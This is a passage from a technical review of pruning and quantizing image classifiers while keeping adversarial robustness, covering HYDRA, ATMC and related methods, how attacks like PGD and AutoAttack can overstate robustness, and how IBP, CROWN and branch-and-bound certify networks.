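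3. Keep the weights with the largest scores and retrain them against attacks.

The second step solves

> minimise over the mask m: loss under attack of the network with weights m · θ, where m has at most k ones and zeros elsewhere

Here θ is the frozen weights. Training adjusts the scores using straight-through gradients, which are computed as if there were no cut-off between kept and removed weights.

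Suppose a layer may keep two of three weights, and their scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.45, so the third starts switched off. If switching it on would lower the loss under attack, each update raises its score a little. Once its score passes 0.5, it replaces the second weight. HYDRA's scores can accumulate many small steps in this way, whereas ATMC's projection resets a pruned weight to zero after each step.

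The starting scores turned out to be essential:

> starting score = √(6 / number of inputs to the neuron or filter) × weight / largest absolute weight in the layer

Each layer therefore starts with a ranking by magnitude, which training then corrects. The table gives the accuracy of a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts at ε = 8/255. Before pruning, this accuracy was 51.9%.

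| Method | 10% kept | 5% kept | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| HYDRA with random starting scores, best of four | 45.2% | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| Removing the smallest weights | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| Training a sparse network from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

With random starting scores, HYDRA did worse than the magnitude rule except at 1%. With scaled scores, it beat that rule by 1.8 points at 10% and by 7.6 points at 1%, where it also raised clean accuracy from 63.2% to 73.2%. Training from scratch was worst at 1%, in line with what Ye and colleagues found for narrow networks.

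Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA usually removed the smallest weights, as the magnitude rule does, but it also removed some large weights and kept smaller ones in their place.

A more surprising experiment tested weight selection by itself. It started with a VGG16 trained without any defence, which had 0% accuracy under attack, and kept half of the weights, chosen using the loss under attack. Accuracy under attack rose to 43.5%, even though the values of the kept weights did not change. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore provide some of the robustness that adversarial training does. However, ATMC keeps a far smaller fraction of the weights.

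To compare HYDRA with ADMM, Sehwag and colleagues used the same form of adversarial training and the same pre-trained networks as Ye and colleagues. On VGG16, HYDRA's accuracy under attack was 45.1%, 44.7% and 37.9% with 10%, 5% and 1% of the weights kept, compared with 44.4%, 43.6% and 34.1% for ADMM. At 1%, HYDRA was also more accurate on six other architectures, by between 2.9 and 6.3 points on five of them. On the sixth, MobileNet-v2, which is compact to begin with, HYDRA reached 26.4% and ADMM failed to train. HYDRA's pruning step took 20 epochs and ADMM's took 100, so the whole ADMM procedure took 1.36 times as long as HYDRA's.

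This is the best evidence against the need for joint training, because the sequential method did better with the same starting networks. But the comparison didn't test ATMC itself. Sehwag and colleagues cite ATMC as an ADMM method, but they used the setup of Ye and colleagues, which has neither the UV + C form nor a single limit for the whole network. We can't compare the published figures for the two methods either, because ATMC was tested against a much weaker attack. Its ResNet34 scored 50.28% with 1% of its weights, and HYDRA's scored 44.4%.

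HYDRA's advantage was smaller in absolute terms on ImageNet. Pruning a ResNet50 to 1% of its weights reduced its attacked accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 32.0% to 13.0% with HYDRA and to 9.8% with the magnitude rule. Removing whole filters also lowered attacked accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 that lost half the filters in each layer had 38.0% with HYDRA and 34.7% with the magnitude rule.

Sehwag and colleagues also quantized their pruned networks after training and reported a loss of less than half a point at 8 bits, even with 1% of the weights. The evidence is convincing for clean accuracy, which was 73.1% at 12 bits and 72.7% at 8, but less so for robustness. PGD can't follow the gradients of the rounded network, so they used an attack that relies only on the network's outputs. Accuracy under that attack rose from 52.4% at 12 bits to 61.2% at 8 and 65.4% at 6. The most likely explanation is that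 rounding weakened the attack, since the unpruned network showed the same rise. The result therefore suggests that quantizing after training loses little clean accuracy, but it doesn't show whether joint quantization gives a more robust network.

### Pruning from the start of training

ATMC, HYDRA and ADMM pruning normally begin with a trained network. Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, start pruning early in the first training run instead. Each weight, or each group of weights that has to be removed together, gets a trainable number M, which decides whether it stays:

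> mask = round( ½ · tanh(M) + ½ )

A positive M gives 1 and keeps the weight, and a negative M gives 0 and removes it. The update of M ignores the rounding, as HYDRA's update of the scores does. To reach the desired size, the method adds a penalty to the classification loss:

> classification loss + b × max( current cost / original cost − target, 0 )

Network size can be measured by the number of weights or the number of operations. The penalty on size disappears once the network meets the target, unlike an ordinary penalty, so the user can specify the size in advance. Training uses a one-step attack from a random starting point, which takes much less computation than seven steps of PGD.

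Vemparala and colleagues compared this with a sequential method in which a reinforcement-learning agent searches for the best amount of pruning in each layer of a trained network. The pruned network then gets 30 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. These are the results for a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, again with clean accuracy before attacked accuracy, under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255:

| What the method removes | Operations left | Pruned after training | Pruned during training |
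|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 84.03% / 38.45% | 84.03% / 38.45% |
| Channels | 70% | 82.78% / 42.47% | 84.52% / 36.91% |
| Channels | 50% | 81.88% / 41.78% | 84.56% / 36.78% |
| Channels | 30% | 74.75% / 36.95% | 83.40% / 36.89% |
| Single weights | 30% | 83.94% / 41.04% | 83.21% / 38.64% |

Vemparala and colleagues say their joint method gives higher clean accuracy at similar robustness. This holds when channel pruning leaves 30% of the operations, where clean accuracy is almost nine points higher than with the sequential method. With 70% or 50% left, attacked accuracy is about five points lower, and when single weights are pruned, the sequential method is better on both measures. Some of the sequential method's advantage may come from the extra fine-tuning, because at 70% and 50% the pruned networks were more robust than the unpruned one. In these results, joint pruning seems most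 useful when many whole channels have to be removed, where a bad choice is hard to repair afterwards.

Their comparison with ATMC is much less informative. They report an attacked accuracy of 53.43% at ε = 8/255 for a ResNet56 with 130,000 weights, and 39% for an ATMC network with 110,000. But they trained their own network at 8/255, while the ATMC network had been trained at 4/255. When Gui and colleagues trained ATMC at 8/255, it reached 48.75% at that size, which cuts the ResNet56's lead from 14 points to under five. The ResNet56 also has higher clean accuracy than that version of ATMC, at 82.68% compared with 75.69%.

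The 53.43% is optimistic because it comes from the seven-step attack used for ATMC. Another ResNet56 that Vemparala and colleagues had pruned by single weights, with a clean accuracy of 83.21%, scored only 38.64% under an attack with 20 larger steps. The two networks were not identical, but their clean accuracies differ by only half a point, so the choice of attack probably explains most of the 15-point gap in attacked accuracy. That gap is far larger than ATMC's lead over any of its baselines.

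### Testing every method in the same way

Most published comparisons in this area are unreliable because they use different attacks, networks and training methods. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning with robustness in mind and classified them by when and how they prune. The survey does not include ATMC. Only nine of the 26 methods had originally been tested with AutoAttack, or ten according to the survey's own table. Piras and colleagues then pruned networks with some of the methods and tested all of those networks with AutoAttack.

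The published accuracies under attack were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the new ones. The change of attack may not explain the whole difference. The published figures were for the original papers' networks, usually under PGD, whereas Piras and colleagues attacked networks they had pruned themselves, and a less successful training run would also lower accuracy. Still, a drop of this size is normal when AutoAttack replaces PGD. When Sehwag and colleagues ran both attacks on their own VGG16 networks, accuracy fell from 51.9% under PGD to 48.3% under AutoAttack before pruning, and from 48.7% to 44.8% with 5% of the weights kept.

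The re-evaluation also found an advantage in letting the kept fraction differ between layers. The first layer of a ResNet for CIFAR-10 shows why. It has 1,728 weights, in 64 filters that each cover 3 × 3 positions in three colour channels. If every layer must keep 1%, this one keeps 17 weights, and at least 47 filters are empty. Keeping the whole layer would add little to the network's size, because later layers have hundreds of thousands of weights or more.

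HARP, one of the methods that Piras and colleagues tested, uses this freedom. It starts from a robust network, learns how much of each layer to keep and which weights, and fine-tunes the network after pruning. Flying Bird, which they also tested, trains a sparse network from the beginning, repeatedly removing some weights and letting others grow back, so it has no separate pruning step. ATMC has some of the same freedom because its limit on non-zeros applies to the whole network. HYDRA and the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues keep the same fixed fraction of weights in every layer.

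More complex pruning methods did not reliably outperform simpler ones. Piras and colleagues found that a simple rule based on weight magnitude could rival much more elaborate methods. HYDRA's results seem to conflict with this, but its lead over its magnitude baseline was under two points when 10% of the weights were kept and became large only at 1%. That baseline also had to remove the same share of every layer. Anyone proposing a complicated method should therefore compare it with a magnitude rule that can choose how much to remove from each layer.

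Newer work has built on learned scores instead of returning to ADMM. *S2AP* (2025) is an addition to HARP, HYDRA and a third method that looks for robust parts of a randomly initialised network. It steers the pruning step towards scores around which the loss is flat, so small changes to the scores raise the loss less. The paper tests each method with and without the addition, using AutoAttack at 8/255 throughout.

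ATMC's gains over two-step pruning, 1.5 to 4 points at 8/255, are no larger than the overstatements of robust accuracy that Piras and colleagues found for other methods. ATMC's ranking could still be right. If AutoAttack lowered both networks' accuracy equally, ATMC would keep its lead, much as the gap between HYDRA's pruned and unpruned networks hardly changed. At a kept fraction of 0.5%, the ranking would reverse only if AutoAttack lowered ATMC's accuracy by at least 3.1 points more than the two-step network's. The overstatements in the benchmark differed from one another by up to 4.7 points, so a reversal is possible. Running AutoAttack on both networks, over several training runs, would settle whether the ranking holds.

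## Testing with attacks, and what a passed test leaves open

When an attack fails on an image, either the network is robust there or the attack was too weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### A vulnerable network that PGD can't fool

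Take a network with a single input x and this margin:

> m(x) = 1 − 4 · max(0, x − 0.6)

The unaltered input is x = 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. A negative margin means the network makes an error. The margin stays at 1 until x reaches 0.6, then falls to zero at x = 0.85 and to −0.6 at x = 1, so the network is not robust.

PGD misses this if it starts at x = 0. The margin is flat there, so the gradient is zero and x stays at 0 however many steps PGD takes. The input would then count as surviving the attack.

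Random starts help, because PGD can follow the slope to x = 1 from any point above 0.6. Those points make up 0.4 of an interval of length 2, so one start in five lands on the slope, and ten starts all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The odds get worse with more inputs, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. If the slope began only where three inputs all exceeded 0.6, one start in 125 would land on it, and ten starts would all miss it 92% of the time.

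Attacking a smoother copy of the network would expose the failure. The copy's margin, 1 − 1.6x, matches the original at x = 0 and x = 1 but has a nonzero slope everywhere. PGD on the copy therefore ends at x = 1, which also fools the original. Widening the allowed range would show that the test itself is faulty. If x can go up to 10, the true worst margin is −36.6, but PGD from x = 0 still finds a margin of 1.

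### The tests in order

Many testers follow a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, a tester should adapt attacks to the defence, use several different kinds and check that they have converged. For a compressed network, a sensible order is:

1. Fix the threat model: the way of measuring changes, the size of ε and what the attacker knows. The usual assumption is that the attacker has the network's weights. This prevents anyone from adjusting the rules after seeing the results.
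2. Attack the final compressed network, including any rounding that the device does. This detects damage from the last compression steps, which an attack on the training copy would miss.
3. Run PGD with many steps and random starts, and keep adding both until accuracy stops falling. This detects attacks that stopped too early or started in a flat region.
4. Run AutoAttack, which detects failures caused by a badly chosen step size or loss.
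5. Attack the full-precision version and try the resulting images on the compressed network. If they fool it more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack isn't getting useful gradients.
6. Try attacks that don't use gradients, including plain random sampling. If they find errors that PGD missed, the gradients are again the likely problem.
7. Design an attack for this particular defence. This detects weaknesses that standard attacks miss because of some unusual step in the network.
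8. Plot accuracy against ε. Accuracy should keep falling as ε grows, so a curve that levels off well above zero means that the attack is failing.

Athalye and colleagues list several of these warning signs, and add that a one-step attack should never do better than one with many steps.

For CIFAR-10, the plot should include ε = 128/255. With a perturbation that large, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns that grey image to a single class, which is correct for only a tenth of the test images, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. An attack that leaves measured accuracy above 10% has missed some of the network's errors.

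### What AutoAttack detects, and what it misses

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, because testers often choose PGD's settings badly. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that start with steps of 2ε and adjust the step size automatically. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then continue from the best point so far.

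The two versions use different losses. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has almost no gradient when the network is very confident. Multiplying all class scores by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

> loss = − (score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

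If the correct class scores 4 and two others score 1 and 0.5, the loss is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0.5), or about −0.86. Scores of 40, 10 and 5 give the same value. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time. On one ResNet18 with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, the attack lowered accuracy only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the new loss.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, so it needs only the network's scores. The network passes AutoAttack on an image only if all four attacks fail.

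The variety of attacks was important for testing k-winners-take-all, a defence somewhat like pruning that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy on clean images was 79.28%. FAB caused no further errors, the two PGD versions lowered accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. The network classified 18.50% of images correctly under all four attacks.

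Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the paper reported. The difference was over 10 points for 13 networks and over 30 points for eight. For the exception, the original test used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and the two results differed by 0.03 points.

AutoAttack was introduced as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. For the k-winners-take-all defence, running Square Attack with more restarts lowered the measured accuracy under attack from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. The table shows four cases in which an adversarially trained network was modified, the third of which comes from the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100.

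| Modification | Attacked accuracy before | After, AutoAttack | After, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on a WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

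MeanSparse is the more relevant to compression, because it simplifies a trained network by replacing activations close to their average with the average. This creates flat regions, much as rounding does. Under AutoAttack, every modification seemed to raise accuracy, by 1.0 to 4.7 points. The gains disappeared when MeanSparse was attacked using substitute gradients and the neural ODE was attacked using images transferred from the unmodified network. The measured accuracies are upper limits, so they don't prove that the modifications did harm, but they do show that AutoAttack can overstate a network's robustness by a few points.

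### How rounding hides gradients

A rounded activation changes in steps as its input rises. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking TinyML* that this stops ordinary gradient attacks because the slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. PGD then has no direction to follow, as at x = 0 in the one-input example. Rounding only the weights, as ATMC does, doesn't have this effect, because the scores still change smoothly with the pixels, apart from the usual ReLU kinks.

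Rounding can also weaken attacks that don't use gradients, because these attacks rely on small changes in the scores. Huckelberry and colleagues cite earlier tests of a small CIFAR-10 network, in which Square Attack lowered the 32-bit version's accuracy from 88.3% to 6.1%, but the 8-bit version's only from 87.5% to 82.3%. These results alone would make 8-bit rounding look like an excellent defence.

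Huckelberry and colleagues then trained a full-precision network to imitate the 8-bit one and attacked the imitation with PGD at ε = 8/255. The altered images lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and its 32-bit counterpart's from 84.8% to 40.2%, so rounding gave no protection against them. Since the 32-bit network lost almost as much accuracy, one explanation is that Square Attack had failed to find the 8-bit network's errors. This is simpler than the researchers' conclusion that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware.

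A tester can avoid the problem by ignoring the rounding when computing gradients, as straight-through training does. Rehman and Shafique (2026) did this in *AERIAL* to check 8-bit EEG decoders, small networks that use electrical signals from the scalp to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. They attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD from five random starts. The table gives averages over nine people for EEGNet, one of their two designs.

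| Version of EEGNet | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| 8 bits, rounded during training | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| Kept fraction 50% | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| Kept fraction 30% | 25.96% | 24.01% |

Images made on the full-precision network fooled the 8-bit versions slightly less often than direct attacks did, leaving accuracies of 22.78% and 22.70%. If rounding had hidden the gradients, these images would have worked more often than direct attacks, so the result is good evidence that the low figures for the 8-bit decoders are realistic. Rehman and Shafique also took the version rounded after training and ran it on a small Nvidia device, where 95 to 98% of its predictions matched the simulation. They conclude that compression that preserves clean accuracy is not a defence.

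Attacked accuracy can be misleading by itself. The most heavily pruned network, in the last row, has the highest attacked accuracy in the table, but its clean accuracy has fallen to about the level of random guessing among four movements.

Transferred images were less effective against pruned networks. Images made on the full network caused about 96% of the drop from a direct attack on the half-pruned EEGNet, and about 90% on the other design. ATMC often removes at least 99% of the weights, so images made on the original dense network may transfer much less well and make the compressed network look more robust than it is. It is better to make the images on the compressed network itself, with any rounding of activations switched off.

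Rehman and Shafique's study covers two small designs without adversarial training and uses only gradient attacks, so the result may not hold for image networks or for activations with fewer bits.

### Defences that failed when others tested them again

Carlini, Rando and colleagues report in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that later tests have shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. A common reason is hidden gradients, also called masked or obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on them. These seven used operations without a useful gradient, randomness, or long chains of computation in which gradients vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

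One of the six, proposed in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), sets some activations to zero at random each time the network runs and scales up the rest. Smaller activations are more likely to be zeroed. The method needs no retraining. Athalye and colleagues reported that their attack reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255.

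That result turned out to be wrong. Guneet Dhillon, who had helped invent the defence, and Carlini, who had helped break it, corrected it together in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The 2018 test had used a faulty copy of the defence that didn't average the outputs of several runs. Against a correct copy, the attack got fewer than half of the images misclassified as its target class, even after more than 10,000 steps.

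But images made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, a sign of hidden gradients. Dhillon and Carlini then used a different attack and reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The defence was ineffective, although the first experiment hadn't shown it. Their erratum is also a reason to test a defence's original code where possible, since a copy can differ in ways that change the result.

In a second case, involving quantization, *EMPIR* (2020) combined networks of different precision and returned the majority vote. The CIFAR-10 version had one full-precision network, one with 2-bit activations and 4-bit weights, and one with 2 bits for both. In the original tests, it was more accurate than an undefended network under all four attacks, while rival defences helped against only one or two.

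All four were standard attacks, and none was adapted to the low-precision networks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested EMPIR again with gradients that passed through the whole ensemble, because rounding might have been hiding the gradients. The paper broke thirteen defences, including EMPIR. Several attacks provide little more evidence than one if they all depend on the same faulty gradient.

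### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

Language-model agents can break some image defences. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of 51 implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the 51 published defence implementations. An agent built for the task broke 11 when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It worked through four stages, from running the network to a full PGD attack, and most failures came early. It got 31 defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients from 22. When hidden gradients led PGD in a useless direction, the agent never found a fix.

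Newer models did better in the conference version of the study, where Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and several agents together broke 37%. Together, the agents broke 87% of the teaching exercises. Nobody helped them during an attack, although people had designed the framework they worked in. These models date from 2025, so current models can probably break more.

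The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the earlier tests, so it is practical to add an agent to the search for an attack designed for a particular defence. *Claudini* (2026), in which agents wrote new attack algorithms for language models, argues that attacks by agents should become the minimum standard for testing any defence. If an agent fails, the tester still has to work out whether the defence is strong or the agent got stuck on the code.

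### Why adversarial training is a different case

ATMC uses adversarial training, so the history of broken defences gives less reason to doubt it than it might seem. Athalye and colleagues found no hidden gradients in the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, and their attacks did not contradict the claims made for it. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against twenty steps of PGD. RobustBench lists 44.04% for their network under AutoAttack, less than two points lower.

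The best results have also improved. As of April 2026, the RobustBench record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71% attacked accuracy, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A very large network, a WideResNet-94-16, achieved this after adversarial training on the usual data plus 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the record was 42.66% attacked accuracy, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

Networks closer to the size a small device can hold score lower. The best ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 list scored 58.50% and was trained with 100 million synthetic images. The list includes two compressed networks, a WideResNet-28-10 pruned with HYDRA (57.14%) and a ResNet-18 pruned with another method (40.41%). The HYDRA network is evidence that pruning can preserve a good deal of robustness under AutoAttack.

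Adversarial training has therefore held up far better than most defences, but the failure of attacks to do much more damage does not prove that the networks are robust. Even the record network fails on about 26 of every 100 test images. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe progress in defending against small changes to images as slow, and blame careless testing for part of the delay.

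### How far ATMC's own tests go

Gui and colleagues mostly tested ATMC with the same attack they used to train it. But ATMC also beat two-step pruning in the four extra tests on CIFAR-10, so its lead doesn't depend on one value of ε or one attack. Any weakness the attacks missed would probably affect both methods, since both use the same adversarial training.

The accuracies themselves are less reliable than the ranking. At ε = 4 or 8 levels, the attack's steps add up to only 1.25ε, while the box is 2ε wide. If the most harmful value for a pixel is at the upper edge, a pixel that starts at a random point in the box has a 37.5% chance of being too far away to reach it.

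Gui and colleagues said in their reply to reviewers that they used random starts throughout, so this limit matters. The reply doesn't give the step size for the 40-step test, but if they kept the same formula, that test would have the same problem, because the formula makes steps shorter as their number rises.

The network of Mądry and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the figures might fall. Its accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 44.04% under AutoAttack. A similar drop would take ATMC's 50.28%, for a ResNet34 that keeps 1% of its weights, to about 44%. A drop of that size would be within the range of overstatements that Piras and colleagues found for other pruning methods.

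Hidden gradients are unlikely to be a serious problem, because ATMC adds no randomness and rounds only the weights. In the tests at eight levels, 8-bit ATMC was also slightly less accurate under PGD than the 32-bit version, whereas hidden gradients would tend to make it look more robust. But all the attacks in these tests use the network's gradients. Gui and colleagues report no results for AutoAttack, transferred images, gradient-free attacks or attacks designed for ATMC. The lack of a gradient-free attack matters most on MNIST, where Croce and Hein tested nine networks and Square Attack gave a lower accuracy for every one than the original paper had reported. A device that also rounds activations would need new tests.

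The range of ε was also narrow. The largest value for CIFAR-10 was eight levels, so the results can't show whether accuracy approaches zero when ε is large enough.

The main tests also did not cover attackers who may change a few pixels a lot. Under the L2 norm, a common limit for CIFAR-10 is a change of total length 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use the whole limit on a single value and move it by 127 levels, far more than the eight levels that the L∞ limit allows. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness to other kinds of change. Pruning could widen the gap between L∞ and L2 robustness, since the benefit that Barsbey and colleagues found from scattered zeros did not carry over in the same way to L2 attacks.

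The missing tests could only lower the upper limit on true robust accuracy. One of the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested also has a lower limit, because its training was designed to make sound bounds possible. Its developers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, which AutoAttack reduced to 93.96%. A verifier had already proved 93.32% of the test images robust, so no future attack within the same threat model can reduce the figure by more than 0.64 points. Gui and colleagues give no lower limit for ATMC.

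## Computing a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a network gives the same answer for every input in a given set. For an image x, a network f and a threat model that allows the box B(x, ε), it establishes that

> f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε)

The proof holds against PGD, AutoAttack and any future attack. It doesn't carry over to another image, a larger ε, another way of measuring changes or another network, including a pruned or rounded copy of the original.

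In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate proves a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a truck as a cat, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake for every allowed version of the picture. They add that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network can be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, even when that distance is so small that the classifier is easy to fool.

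### Interval bound propagation

IBP, the cheapest method, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. Let c be the midpoints of the intervals entering a layer and r their half-widths. At the input, c is the image and every entry of r is ε. A layer with weights W and offsets b then gives

> new midpoints = Wc + b
>
> new half-widths = |W| r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. ReLU replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. After the last layer, the lower limit on the margin is the bound. If it is positive for every wrong class, the verifier has its proof.

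The last step is more precise if the verifier subtracts the class scores before bounding them. Suppose the score for "cat" can be anything from 0 to 3 and the score for "truck" is always 1 higher. If the verifier bounds the scores separately, the lowest margin for a truck is truck's lowest score minus cat's highest, 1 − 3 = −2, although the true margin is always 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) avoids this by building the subtraction into the last layer.

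*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that IBP needs only two forward passes through the network, but its bounds are imprecise. In the first layer, each interval's half-width is ε times the sum of the absolute weights in a row, and the largest of these sums limits how much the layer can amplify an L∞ change. If the largest row sum in each of seven layers is 5, the half-widths can grow to up to 78,125 times ε. The true range of the outputs may be far narrower, because IBP doesn't account for neurons depending on the same pixels.

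A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the problem:

> m(x) = 0.5 + max(0, x) − 0.9 · max(0, x), for x between −1 and 1

Unit A raises the margin and unit B lowers it. Both compute max(0, x), so they always have the same value, and the margin is 0.5 + 0.1 · max(0, x), with a true minimum of 0.5. IBP correctly bounds each unit between 0 and 1, but then uses the worst-case value of each one separately, A = 0 and B = 1, a combination that no input produces. This gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.4, so IBP fails to certify the network even though it is robust.

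| Network | True smallest margin | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both units | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| B pruned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A pruned | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Pruning B makes the network certifiable but no more robust, since the true minimum was already 0.5. Pruning A leaves 0.5 − 0.9 · max(0, x), which is −0.4 at x = 1. IBP returns −0.4 for both the robust two-unit network and the vulnerable network without A, so a negative bound does not show that an attack exists. All three networks have a margin of 0.5 at the unaltered input x = 0, so clean accuracy can't distinguish them.

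A rule that removes the smallest weight would prune B here, which happens to be harmless. If the weights were 0.9 for A and 1 for B, the full network would have a true minimum of 0.4, and the same rule would prune A and lower the minimum to −0.5.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that the IBP bound can be quite weak for general networks, but that a network can adapt during training until the bound becomes tight.

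### Linear relaxation

CROWN, the method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), bounds each neuron by linear functions instead of constants, which lets the bounds account for the pixels that neurons share.

Suppose the verifier already knows that the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit simply returns z. If u is at most zero, it returns 0. Both cases are exactly linear. Only a unit whose input can have either sign, called an unstable unit, needs an approximation, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

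> αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1

CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards through the layers, replacing each unit with whichever line gives a valid lower bound, until only pixels remain. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin inside the box. The function's minimum over the box is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of its absolute coefficients. If two neurons depend on the same pixel in opposite ways, their contributions to that pixel's coefficient cancel, which cannot happen in IBP.

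In the two-unit network, both units have l = −1 and u = 1. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and CROWN uses it for B because B lowers the margin. For A it uses αx. This gives

> m(x) ≥ 0.5 + αx − 0.45(x + 1) = 0.05 + (α − 0.45)x

With α = 0 the bound is −0.4, the same as with IBP, and with α = 1 it is −0.5, which is worse. With α = 0.45 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.05, which proves that the network is robust. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient steps to search for good slopes. But no slope gives a bound above 0.05, far below the true value of 0.5, so if a slightly different network were robust, even the best slope could fail to prove it.

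The additional precision takes much more computation, because CROWN needs l and u for every hidden neuron to draw the lines, and finding them takes a separate backward calculation for each layer. For seven fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons, IBP takes about 14 million multiplications per image and CROWN takes tens of billions. Graphics cards can handle this for networks of moderate size.

### Branch and bound

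When the bound is negative but no attack succeeds, the verifier can pick an unstable unit and split the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier drops every case with a positive bound and splits the others again. The search ends with a proof when no cases remain, with a counterexample when it finds an input that the network misclassifies, or without an answer if it runs out of time.

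The two-unit network needs only one split. For x between −1 and 0 both units return 0, and for x between 0 and 1 both return x. The margin is linear in each case, and the bound is the exact minimum, 0.5. Dividing the input range also works, even with IBP, but takes more pieces. IBP gives lower bounds of 0.5 for x from −1 to 0, 0.05 from 0 to 0.5, and 0.1 from 0.5 to 1.

A split helps only if the verifier uses the new condition elsewhere. Suppose it splits on A and takes the case x ≥ 0, but keeps the old lines for B and still minimises over the whole range from −1 to 1. The bound is then −0.5, but minimising only over x ≥ 0 raises it to 0.05. In a deep network, a condition on a hidden neuron doesn't give a simple range for each pixel. β-CROWN, another extension of CROWN, efficiently includes such conditions in the linear bounds.

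Branch and bound is a complete method for ReLU networks, meaning that with enough time it determines whether the network is robust at any given image. IBP and CROWN alone are incomplete, because a negative bound doesn't show whether the network is robust. The difficulty with branch and bound is that each split can double the number of cases, so 100 unstable units could lead to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

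Verifiers therefore try the fastest methods first. De Palma runs IBP, CROWN and a PGD attack on each image, and uses branch and bound only if all three are inconclusive, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. For a network trained to be certifiable on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma estimates that verification takes about 30 hours for the whole test set, or 11 seconds per image. Training the network took under five hours, not counting the time to train the separate network it learned from.

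### Why exact verification is NP-hard

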